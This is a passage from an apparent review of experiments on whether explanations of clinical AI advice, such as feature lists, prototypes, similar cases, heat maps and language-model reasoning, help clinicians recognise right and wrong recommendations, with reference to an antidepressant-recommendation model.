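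For one patient, both lists explained the same correct prediction. The top factor on the first list was the vital sign that later set off the hospital's alarm, but the second list did not include it. A nurse who judged the alert by how well the explanation fitted might have accepted or doubted it depending on which list they saw.

A feature list that seems to fit the patient is a good reason to trust a recommendation only if lists fit more often when the recommendation is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a tool recommends a drug to each of 100 patients and is right for 70 of them. If the list seems to fit 60% of patients whether or not the recommendation is right, it will fit 42 patients with right recommendations and 18 with wrong ones. The tool is right for 70% of these 60 patients, the same as its overall rate. If the list instead fits 80% of patients with right recommendations and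 40% of those with wrong ones, it will fit 56 and 12 patients respectively, and the tool is right for 82% of these 68. Nobody has published how often the Aifred tool's lists seem to fit when its recommendations are right and when they are wrong.

There is reason to suspect they would not differ much. The woman with severe depression in the simulation was exhausted and had slowed movements, so a list that included fatigue would have seemed to fit her whichever drug it accompanied. Similarity displays have the same problem, because a patient can clearly resemble cluster C even if the model is wrong about which drug works best for that cluster.

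A list of features that does not fit may be more informative than one that does, because it can expose an error. If the list includes unemployment and the patient has a job, the doctor has found a mistake in the data and should not rely on the prediction until someone corrects it. But a feature that only seems irrelevant is a weaker reason to reject the advice, because developers train these models partly to find patterns that clinicians do not already know, and a doctor who accepts only familiar reasons will miss them.

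The Australian clinicians considered accuracy as well as fit when judging the tool. Six indicated that accurate predictions increase trust more than accurate explanations do, and the group generally did not mind that the lists disagreed as long as the alerts were right. Rahman and colleagues had deliberately chosen cases with correct alerts, so the study could not show whether a plausible explanation would make a false alarm more convincing. This matters on a ward, where a nurse has to respond before anyone knows whether an alert is correct.

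### Explanations for surprising advice

Primary care clinicians in another study saw little use for an explanation with every prediction. In an earlier experiment, AI recommendations had not made clinicians' antidepressant choices more accurate. Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) then developed a new prototype with clinicians' help, described in *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*. Ten clinicians took part in the first round of 30-minute sessions and eight in the second, including four from the first. The prototype predicted whether a patient would drop out of treatment, showed the features behind that prediction, and marked antidepressants as favourable or unfavourable for the patient according to rules written by experts.

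The clinicians rarely brought up trust themselves. When asked about it, they said that a short appointment leaves no time to assess each prediction. They would instead decide once whether to use a tool, based on trials, colleagues' experience or a medical society's endorsement. One clinician said the features behind the dropout prediction "just feel a little random" and could not see how they would affect treatment.

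For the second round, Jacobs and colleagues replaced the feature chart with a link to information about how the model had been validated. They also added a graph of the dropout predictions for all patients, because their clinical collaborators had found a single prediction hard to interpret on its own. The graph resembles a feature-distribution comparison, except that it shows the spread of the model's predictions instead of a symptom.

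Clinicians did want some of the new version's outputs explained. When the prototype gave an apparently healthy, middle-aged woman a high risk of dropping out, one clinician wondered who could have a low risk. Others asked whether the cause was side effects or a drug that did not work. The clinicians often abandoned recommendations that contradicted guidelines or their own knowledge. But one who saw nortriptyline, an older antidepressant, marked as favourable said they would look more closely at whether the patient had pain or migraines that the drug could also treat.

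Jacobs and colleagues therefore recommend on-request explanations of why the advice differs from standard care. For example, the software might explain that guidelines favour sertraline but that the patient's migraines make nortriptyline worth considering. Such an explanation would help when the doctor has to choose between surprising advice and their own plan, rather than giving them a reason to trust advice they already agree with. The prototype did not include this feature, so the proposal is based on what clinicians said they lacked, not on a test of whether it would help them.

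### Familiarity and workarounds

Rahman and colleagues also concluded that explanations matter most when clinicians first encounter a tool and less as they gain experience with it. This is plausible, and 11 of the 14 participants mentioned repeated use, consistent performance or seeing how patients fared as a source of trust. But each participant was interviewed only once, for up to an hour, and none reported having used an AI-based decision support tool at work, so the conclusion rests on how they expected their needs to change.

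It may also apply better to intensive care than to depression. A nurse who receives a warning of deterioration learns within hours whether it was right, and after fifty alerts has a fair idea of the tool's accuracy, but a doctor who prescribes an antidepressant waits weeks for the result. Growing trust in a depression tool could easily come from habit alone, as the rising ratings in the Aifred simulation suggest.

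*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) analysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians cared less about how a model works than about what to do with its output and how much weight to give it, while the experts concentrated on performance figures. The earlier *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* used the same interviews, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Only eight of the 26 clinicians invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

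One clinician said that for an 80-year-old who was fitter than most people of that age, they would enter an age of 70 to see how the prediction changed. This is a sensible way to test the model, but in software that compares patients, it would also move the patient closer to younger groups, and a colleague who opened the chart later could not tell that the age was false. A display could avoid this by letting clinicians try different values without changing the patient's record.

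### Stated views and actual decisions

*Towards HCXAI* (Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, 2026) reports a small study of healthcare professionals, based on six interviews and 41 questionnaires. Participants ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in trust, although they consistently wanted explanations too. The primary care clinicians similarly preferred trial results to feature charts. But the rankings may reflect what participants thought ought to matter rather than what influences them when they use a tool.

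Studies in medical imaging have measured both clinicians' opinions of explanations and their accuracy when using them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews a survey in which 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM high ratings for understandability and trust. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. The review also covers an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with a prediction, and finally with a prediction and a highlighted image. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the highlighting added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The survey and the experiment used different highlighting methods, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but the survey alone could not have shown whether the images improved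 accuracy.

Interviews can reveal problems that an experiment might miss. An experiment that supplied every patient's data in advance would not have uncovered the Dutch clinician's habit of changing a patient's age, and a count of correct choices would not have shown that primary care clinicians did not know what to do about a high dropout risk.

Clinicians' predictions about their own behaviour are less dependable. Half of the physicians in the Aifred simulation said they would use the tool for all their patients with depression, but they had used it for only three short consultations. In the Australian interviews, clinicians described AI output as a prompt to review the patient and said the final decision was theirs. DHInsights, a trade publication, describes a July 2026 experiment that tested this kind of independence. Doctors had to judge whether a treatment for an invented disease worked,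 after an AI system had wrongly classified patients as having high or low sensitivity to it. They tended to trust the classification even when the results contradicted it.

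## Experiments with similar cases, prototypes and distribution charts

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a patient-to-cluster distance chart changes clinicians' decisions. In the closest controlled experiments, people saw prototypes, example images, similar past cases or a model's record on similar cases. Most of these experiments used medical images, which are easier to compare by eye than symptom scores.

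### Resemblance, outcomes and the model's record

Suppose the software finds 20 past patients who resemble the doctor's current patient and who took venlafaxine. It could describe those patients so that the doctor can check whether they are a sensible comparison, show that 12 of them recovered, or show how often the model's predictions for them were right. Each kind of information could change a decision in a different way, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the others.

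Recovery rates and the model's record are easy to confuse. The table shows two invented models that each made a yes-or-no prediction for the same 20 patients:

| | Predicted recovery, recovered | Predicted recovery, did not recover | Predicted no recovery, recovered | Predicted no recovery, did not recover | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 12 of 20 |
| Model 2 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 18 of 20 |

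Twelve patients recovered in each row, so a display of outcomes would look the same whichever model the hospital used. A display of the model's accuracy on these patients would give the doctor a reason to rely on model 2 and be wary of model 1. A model can also be very accurate for patients who do badly. If only two of the 20 had recovered, a model that predicted no recovery for everyone would have been right 18 times.

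A prediction such as a 46% chance of recovery cannot be checked against one patient's outcome, so the model's accuracy has to be measured across a group. If the model predicted about 46% for 100 similar patients and only 30 recovered, it overestimated the chance of recovery for patients of this kind. For a treatment model, accuracy can be measured only for the drugs that patients actually took.

The DPNN's chart shows how closely a patient matches each cluster, and the remission rates show how patients in each cluster fared. Closeness doesn't measure how reliable the model is for this patient, although a doctor could easily take a close match as a sign that the model is reliable.

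### Prototypes in fetal ultrasound

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a model that estimates the age of a pregnancy from an ultrasound image of the fetal head. The network, adapted from ProtoPNet, compares the image with 65 prototypes, weights the similarities and chooses one of 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. The similarities are part of the calculation, as the distances are in the DPNN.

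Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, all working in the UK, estimated gestational age from 65 images in three stages, at least 24 hours apart. They had no help in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and saw both the estimate and an explanation in the third. The explanation marked regions of the ultrasound and showed the regions of training images, or prototypes, that they resembled. Sixty-five prototypes would have been too many to show, so the researchers removed weak connections from the network. Four prototypes then accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, up from 42%.

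The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The final 1.4-day improvement was not statistically significant. Nicolson and colleagues used a test meant for separate groups, although the same ten clinicians took part in every stage. A paired comparison of the ten individual changes they published gives a 95% interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the result is inconclusive. The order of the stages was also fixed, so practice could account for some of the change.

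With explanations, error fell for six clinicians, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% of images, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped revealing the model's estimates. That clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

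The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so anything that made clinicians follow it more was likely to help them. A clinician who copied every estimate would have beaten the 14.3-day average by almost five days. Lower error therefore isn't evidence that the explanations helped clinicians recognise the model's mistakes.

Nicolson and colleagues tried to measure this separately. Because an age estimate is rarely exactly right, they counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, and ignored it otherwise. Suppose the true age is 30 weeks, a clinician first estimates 29, the model predicts 33 and the clinician changes to 31. This counts as over-reliance because the model was further off than the clinician, although the final estimate is no worse than the first. Appropriate reliance rose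 from 65.8% of images to 69.2% with explanations, but the change was not significant.

Some of the clinicians' confusion arose because the prototypes weren't tied to one class. ProtoPNet normally ties each prototype to a single class, but Nicolson and colleagues dropped this rule because the same feature can be useful at several ages. One clinician could not understand why some explanations showed pregnancies at a completely different stage. The DPNN's prototypes aren't tied to a particular drug either, so a doctor could also be puzzled to see the same prototype contribute to a high probability for one drug and a low probability for another.

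The explanations did not increase trust. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, a change small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians were also less comfortable with the idea of using such software in their own practice after the study (3.5) than before it (4.3).

Participants who rated the explanations as helpful tended to be the ones who improved, which was not the case for the intensive care doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' study. But they gave these ratings after the last stage, and neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used the results to decide in advance who should see explanations.

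The model is closely related to the DPNN, but its display differs. Clinicians compared image regions instead of symptom scores and did not see distances to a fixed set of groups. The sonographers also had to judge fetal age by eye, although they normally measure the fetus and have no training in visual estimates. They may therefore have deferred to the model more than a psychiatrist would when choosing a familiar drug.

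### A typical X-ray beside the patient's own

A much larger experiment, run in the United States in 2022, used a fictional assistant called ChestAId. In it, 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with the assistant's advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some doctors saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the assistant had found the patient's X-ray similar to it.

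The researchers called the typical X-ray a "global" explanation. This term often means general information about how a model works, but the doctors saw a prototype.

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |

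Boxes had a statistically significant 7.5-point advantage when the advice was right. They did slightly worse when it was wrong, but that difference is not statistically significant and is based on only a quarter of the diagnoses.

About half of the advantage comes from two of the eight X-rays. After correct advice, 64% of doctors with the box diagnosed a rib fracture correctly, compared with 46% of those with the typical X-ray. For a hiatus hernia, the figures were 97% and 80%. Without these two cases, the gap shrinks to 3.7 points (96.6% compared with 92.9%). A box shows the doctor where to look for a small fracture, but another patient's X-ray doesn't. This advantage would matter less in depression, where a doctor who has already recorded the patient's insomnia doesn't need help finding it.

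Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy with both explanations. Among doctors who saw the typical X-ray, accuracy fell from 85.3% with right advice to 26.1% with wrong advice. Harder cases cannot explain this drop, because each X-ray was shown with right advice to some doctors and wrong advice to others, at random. In principle, doctors could have noticed that the patient's X-ray did not look much like the example, but most either did not notice or did not act on it.

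The researchers also measured how quickly doctors aligned their diagnosis with the advice, and interpreted faster alignment as reliance without verification. Doctors aligned faster when shown boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. Doctors who saw a typical X-ray may have checked more carefully, but the extra time did not make them significantly better at rejecting bad advice. Doctors' ratings of how useful the advice was also did not differ significantly between the explanations.

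Radiologists who received correct advice did better with boxes than with example X-rays, but only when the assistant reported low confidence. In those cases, the researchers had chosen a subtler example X-ray to imitate a less confident model. The quality of the example may therefore matter as much as the type of explanation. A patient-to-cluster display has a similar weakness for patients at the edge of a cluster, because the typical member is a poor comparison for them.

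The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether a typical X-ray is better than no explanation. Radiologists chose the examples by hand, without a model calculating similarity. The result shows how doctors respond to a well-chosen prototype, but a real system might choose worse ones.

### Four examples of the suggested diagnosis

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) included the comparison that the ChestAId experiment lacked. In the experiment, 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays from a list of 14 options. Each physician had no AI advice for three X-rays, a suggested diagnosis alone for three, a suggested diagnosis with an optional heat map for three, and a suggested diagnosis with four X-rays of other patients in whom physicians had confirmed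 that diagnosis for the last three. The AI was right two-thirds of the time.

The overall column below is calculated from the published accuracies:

| What the physician saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

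Solomon and colleagues conclude that the examples outperformed the other kinds of help, but the evidence is weak. When the AI was right, accuracy was five percentage points higher with examples than with the diagnosis alone. The 95% intervals overlapped widely, at 57% to 81% with examples and 51% to 76% with the diagnosis alone. Each physician saw three X-rays with examples, and the advice was correct for about two of them, so the difference amounts to roughly seven diagnoses across the whole experiment.

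When the AI suggested the wrong disease, physicians who saw four confirmed cases of that disease were no more accurate than those who saw only the suggested diagnosis (27% for both). The examples were meant to help doctors catch such mistakes, since confirmed cases of the wrong disease should look different from the patient.

Solomon and colleagues' experiment shows no sign that wrong AI advice made physicians less accurate. The researchers also suggest that physicians trusted the AI too much, because they did much worse when it was wrong. But physicians without AI got only 24% of the same X-rays right, and the researchers acknowledge that these images were hard. The ChestAId experiment is much better evidence of over-reliance because it paired each X-ray with both right and wrong advice.

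The software chose the four examples because they had the suggested diagnosis, not because they were especially similar to the patient, and left the comparison to the physician. An equivalent for depression would be to show four people who recovered on the recommended drug and let the doctor decide whether the current patient is like them. That would be risky because the doctor would see only the successes. The X-ray examples don't have this problem because they show what the disease looks like, not whether a treatment works.

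### Similar images of skin disease

Skin disease is a better test of similar-case explanations because the software can search for images that resemble the patient's. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Tschandl and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with three kinds of support: probabilities for each diagnosis, a single probability of malignancy, or images of similar lesions. The probabilities for each diagnosis improved accuracy more than the similar images did.

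A later experiment supports the same conclusion. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xuhai Xu led the study, and *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. The preprint by Daneshjou and Ghassemi (2025) and their colleagues reports a sample of 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. The physicians listed the diseases that an image might show, while the lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous.

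Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes participants who received either a prediction with a confidence level or a prediction explained with similar images, a heat map or text from a large language model. AI help generally improved accuracy in both groups, but physicians did best with the prediction alone and the text helped them least, so similar images fell somewhere in between.

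Of the experiments described here, this one most directly compares similar cases with no explanation in a large group of clinicians, and its results do not favour similar cases. One possible reason is that a physician who already has a diagnosis in mind gains little from more images that support the AI's diagnosis. Xu made the related point that physicians caught bad explanations because they checked the AI against their own training, whereas lay people used the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the two groups had different tasks, so expertise may not be the only reason they behaved differently.

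Lay people improved with every kind of explanation, mostly because they deferred to an accurate model. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said that wrong advice hurt their performance more than right advice helped it, so the overall effect depends on how often the model is right. If right advice raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 30, a model that is right 90% of the time would produce an average gain of 6 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30), and one that is right 70% of the time would produce an average loss of 2. Models that predict antidepressant response are far from 90% accurate, so deferring to them would be more dangerous.

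People also deferred more when they saw the explanation before making their own diagnosis. A depression tool could avoid this by having the doctor choose a drug before it shows the chart, although that would take time in a short appointment.

Zewe also reports that the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but people did much better when an image had atypical or unrelated features. The nearest past cases are also least informative for atypical patients.

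### How often the model was right on similar cases

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested the model's record directly in an experiment with 272 US adults, who were recruited online and were not clinicians. Participants were asked to predict whether a person in California earned more than $80,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and working hours. The researchers chose this task partly because it needs no expert knowledge.

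The AI was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Behzad and colleagues trained a separate decision tree to predict whether the forest would be right or wrong. This tree sorted people into groups, and the display showed how often the forest had been right in the current person's group. For example, it might show an overall accuracy of 80% and an accuracy of 82.5% for similar individuals.

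The tree grouped people as "similar" if they were alike on features that helped to predict the forest's errors, so two people with very different lives could be in one group. The DPNN's training doesn't directly make the model equally reliable for everyone in a cluster, so a single accuracy figure for cluster C could hide poor performance for some patients.

Each participant practised on 10 people and then made 40 predictions for a bonus. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

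| What the group saw | Average correct answers (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31.2 | 78.0% |
| AI prediction | 31.6 | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 31.8 | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 33.0 | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar individuals | 32.6 | 81.5% |

People who saw the AI's accuracy for similar individuals did significantly better than the group that had no AI, while people who saw only its overall accuracy did not. This doesn't establish that showing accuracy for similar individuals works better than showing overall accuracy. Those two groups differed by 1.9 percentage points, and the published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way.

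The ordinary confidence score did at least as well, and a model can usually produce one without searching for similar cases. Participants who accepted every prediction would have scored 32, and those shown the record on similar cases averaged only slightly more.

Behzad and colleagues also looked at when people followed the AI. Four of its eight mistakes came with a low confidence score or record, which was a useful warning, and the other four with a high one, which was misleading. The study reports its results as odds, which are hard to picture, so the table converts them into percentages, assuming that people who saw only the prediction followed 70% of the advice in every situation.

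| What the group saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed, low figure shown | Wrong advice followed, high figure shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI prediction | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Prediction and confidence | 83% | 59% | 87% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar individuals | 84% | 56% | 81% |

People sensibly followed the AI more when the figures showed a good record and less when they showed a poor one. But this made them more likely to accept a mistake when the record was misleadingly good, and the increase was statistically significant.

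*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) uses this experiment to make recommendations for physicians. It describes the record on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support this. In those cases, people who saw the record followed the wrong advice more often than people who saw only the prediction. They followed it somewhat less often than people who saw the confidence score, but that difference was not significant.

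The result may not apply to medicine. Raees and Papangelis warn that experiments in which crowd workers do complex tasks may not measure appropriate reliance accurately. Participants in the income experiment also learned after every answer whether they were right, so they could learn how far to trust the figures, whereas a doctor who prescribes an antidepressant gets no immediate feedback.

The amount of data required is another obstacle. The tree had 517 nodes, which means 259 final groups if every split was binary. Its training data covered about 138,000 people, or more than 500 per group on average. Dividing the DPNN's 5,438 patients into 259 groups would leave an average of only 21 in each, and fewer than three per treatment.

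A record based on so few patients would be very noisy. If a model was right on nine of ten similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. A developer could reduce the noise by combining this record with the model's overall accuracy. If the overall accuracy were 70% and were given the same weight as 20 extra patients, the estimate would be (9 + 14) ÷ (10 + 20), or about 77%, which is probably nearer the truth than 90%. With only three clusters, each group would be large enough, but its accuracy would be less specific to the individual patient.

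### Neighbours, distributions and distances

Some displays show similar cases along with a summary of their classes. In 2022, Suresh and colleagues built one for classifying heartbeats from electrocardiograms. It showed a heartbeat's nearest neighbours individually and in aggregate. In a small study, physicians using it were better able to connect the model's uncertainty with medically relevant factors than when they used a feature-importance display. If the nearest neighbours belong to several classes, a physician can see that the case is ambiguous. A chart that shows only closeness scores for clusters would not show this ambiguity, because patients in one cluster can have very different outcomes.

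There is even less evidence for feature-distribution comparisons. In 2023, Bhattacharya and colleagues included charts of patient data in a dashboard for diabetes risk, along with feature-importance and example-based explanations. Healthcare professionals and patients rated how understandable, useful and trustworthy they found each kind, and preferred the charts that compared a patient's values with the wider data. This is encouraging for the DPNN's histograms, but the study did not test whether the charts helped anyone recognise a wrong prediction.

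The large literature on prototypes in medical imaging doesn't fill the gap. *Deep Prototype Learning* analysed 101 core papers in detail and found that only 26 gave explicit explanations based on cases or parts of images, and only four of those 26 tested whether the explanations were faithful to the model. The survey also excludes models that use only tables of patient data, the kind of data behind the DPNN's charts.

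Those charts place different demands on a doctor from the displays in these experiments. The DPNN's feature-by-feature chart would contain 57 closeness scores if it showed all 19 features for all three clusters, and a psychiatrist would have to decide which of them matter for the choice of drug. Nicolson and colleagues thought they had to cut their explanation to about four prototypes.

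## Experiments with other kinds of explanation

Many more clinicians have taken part in tests of feature lists, heat maps and written reasons than in tests of similarity displays. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice, each with at least 30 participants. Nineteen examined explanations, and 13 of those measured performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

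These counts are only a rough guide. The review counts anything that researchers intended to explain or clarify the AI's decisions as an explanation, so the 13 studies cover very different displays. One of the two harmful results comes from Tschandl and colleagues' skin cancer experiment, in which similar images helped less than plain probabilities. One of the five gains appears to come from the ChestAId experiment, which compared boxes with typical X-rays and had no group that saw advice without an explanation. The counts also give small studies that could have missed an effect the same weight as large ones.

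Wrong advice had a more consistent effect, lowering clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that measured this. Clinicians could partly tell correct advice from wrong advice, since they followed correct advice more often and rated it as more useful. Explanations lowered trust in wrong advice in two studies, but in three they made clinicians more likely to accept it. In one of those three, they also made clinicians accept more correct advice, which suggests that the explanations persuaded clinicians without helping them judge whether the advice was right.

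Most of this evidence comes from tasks unlike choosing an antidepressant. Of the 45 studies, 29 used images or video, 36 concerned diagnosis and only three concerned prescribing. Twelve used simulated AI, and only two took place in real clinical settings. Jackson and colleagues point out that reading an image may depend more on visual search than on the reasoning that other decisions require. Their minimum of 30 participants also excludes small studies, such as Nicolson and colleagues' test of prototypes with ten clinicians.

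### Antidepressant choices with right and wrong recommendations

One experiment tested explanations on the decision the DPNN is meant to support. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five experts had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A participant's score was the experts' rating of the chosen drug.

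Each participant saw 17 cases, five without AI and 12 with a recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes, and made a third of the recommendations wrong. For a patient with hypertensive heart disease, for example, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which is less suitable for such patients according to published guidelines.

Some recommendations had no explanation, and others had a placebo explanation, which stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. A feature list highlighted four items from the patient's history, and a list of prescribing rules linked the patient's symptoms or other illnesses to suitable drugs, such as a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. The last column below is calculated from the published scores, using the two-to-one mix of right and wrong recommendations.

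| Explanation | Score with right recommendation | Score with wrong recommendation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.362 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 0.342 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 | 0.352 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.369 |

Without AI, clinicians scored 0.357. Wrong recommendations lowered the score significantly, to 0.299, while right ones raised it to 0.384, an increase that could be due to chance. Because there were twice as many right recommendations as wrong ones, the two effects cancelled out, and clinicians averaged 0.356 with AI. A clinician who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.667.

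Scores were lowest when a wrong recommendation came with a feature list, and significantly lower than without AI. This doesn't establish that the list made the wrong advice more harmful, because scores were also low when wrong advice came without an explanation. The two scores differ by 0.036, and the published intervals imply a margin of error of about 0.07. Among the conditions with wrong advice, scores were highest when the explanation gave prescribing rules, but this could also be chance. If the difference is real, it would favour explanations that connect a patient's features to a particular drug, which a chart of distances to clusters does not do.

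Clinicians who were unfamiliar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, and those who were extremely familiar with it only 5% of the time. But clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the AI as more useful. Picking one of the 24 drugs at random would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, so some of the extremely familiar clinicians may not have answered carefully. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants over two days through social media and personal contacts, and offered a $20 gift card.

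The scores measure agreement with five experts, not whether patients recovered. The feature lists did not describe how a model reached the recommendations, since no model had produced them. The experiment therefore shows how clinicians respond to a plausible list. This is still useful because a clinician usually cannot tell whether a real list accurately describes the model's reasoning.

### Explanations on medical images

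Jabbour and colleagues' randomised vignette study (*JAMA*, 2023) tested whether image explanations protect clinicians from systematically wrong AI. The advice included deliberately biased predictions about pneumonia. Jackson and colleagues list the study among those in which wrong advice lowered performance and among those in which explanations did not affect performance.

Explanations had a more favourable result in an experiment on brain scans. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports on an article in *The Lancet Digital Health* that matches an earlier preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024). Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised clinicians and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. They read every scan three times in separate sessions, once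 without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right for 80% of the scans.

Participants rejected correct advice too often, especially when they were uncertain. Gaube and colleagues report that explained advice reduced this under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Yesil gives an odds ratio of 1.84 for accuracy with correct, explained advice compared with no AI. If accuracy without AI were 80%, this would raise it to about 88%. Because that baseline had neither the prediction nor the annotations, the odds ratio combines the effects of both.

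The main finding, that under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance, depends partly on how accurate the AI was. When the AI is right for 40 of the 50 scans, a clinician who rejects 15% of the right advice and accepts half of the wrong advice makes six errors from under-reliance and five from over-reliance. If the AI were right for only 30 scans, the same clinician would make 4.5 errors from under-reliance and ten from over-reliance. Antidepressant models are much less accurate than this AI, so over-reliance on them could easily be the larger problem.

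Part of the benefit may come from showing clinicians where to look, as with the boxes in the ChestAId experiment. A similarity chart does not do this.

### Reasons in words

Language models can explain their advice in sentences, which are easier to read than a heat map or a chart. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases, either without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

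Radiologists' accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher with step-by-step reasoning than without AI, and 7.2 points higher than with the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. But asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also changed its answers, which were right in 80% of the cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with the diagnosis alone. The reasoning group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but not in an analysis restricted to cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong. That analysis left out some cases where AI help could have mattered most, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

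The table shows how often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis. For the group that saw five diagnoses, it counts only the first on the list.

| What the radiologist saw | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
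| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were not noticeably better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than those who saw only the diagnosis. They rejected more wrong diagnoses than the group that saw five diagnoses, but the model made its mistakes on different cases in each group. In the step-by-step group, only four of the 20 cases had a wrong diagnosis.

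Spitzer and colleagues suggest that named options, such as the five diagnoses, can make a list look complete, so that doctors stop considering anything else. A similarity chart with three clusters could have the same effect when a patient does not fit any of them.

The skin disease experiment described earlier also included written reasons. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports that the accuracy of the 153 primary care physicians rose by about 26 percentage points with a prediction alone and by about 18 with written reasons. The 95% interval for this eight-point difference runs from 21 points worse to four points better with written reasons, and the four kinds of advice did not differ significantly. The result is weak evidence that explanations reduce physicians' accuracy, but it gives no reason to expect a benefit.

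### Sleep recordings and kidney disease

Two smaller studies are closer to how clinicians would use such software at work. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight sleep specialists to mark arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings. The specialists worked without AI, with unexplained AI suggestions, and with a transparent version that also showed the model's confidence and the signals that had contributed most. They saw the AI's suggestions either from the start or only in a review afterwards.

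When the specialists used the AI for a later review, the transparent version improved their marking of individual arousals by about 30% compared with the unexplained version. This is the most encouraging result for explanations among the recent experiments. However, Kraft and colleagues scored the specialists against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so moving towards the AI's answers would tend to raise a specialist's score. The transparent version also added confidence scores, so the benefit may not come from the explanation of the signals. It took longer to use, and most participants preferred having help from the start, which was faster.

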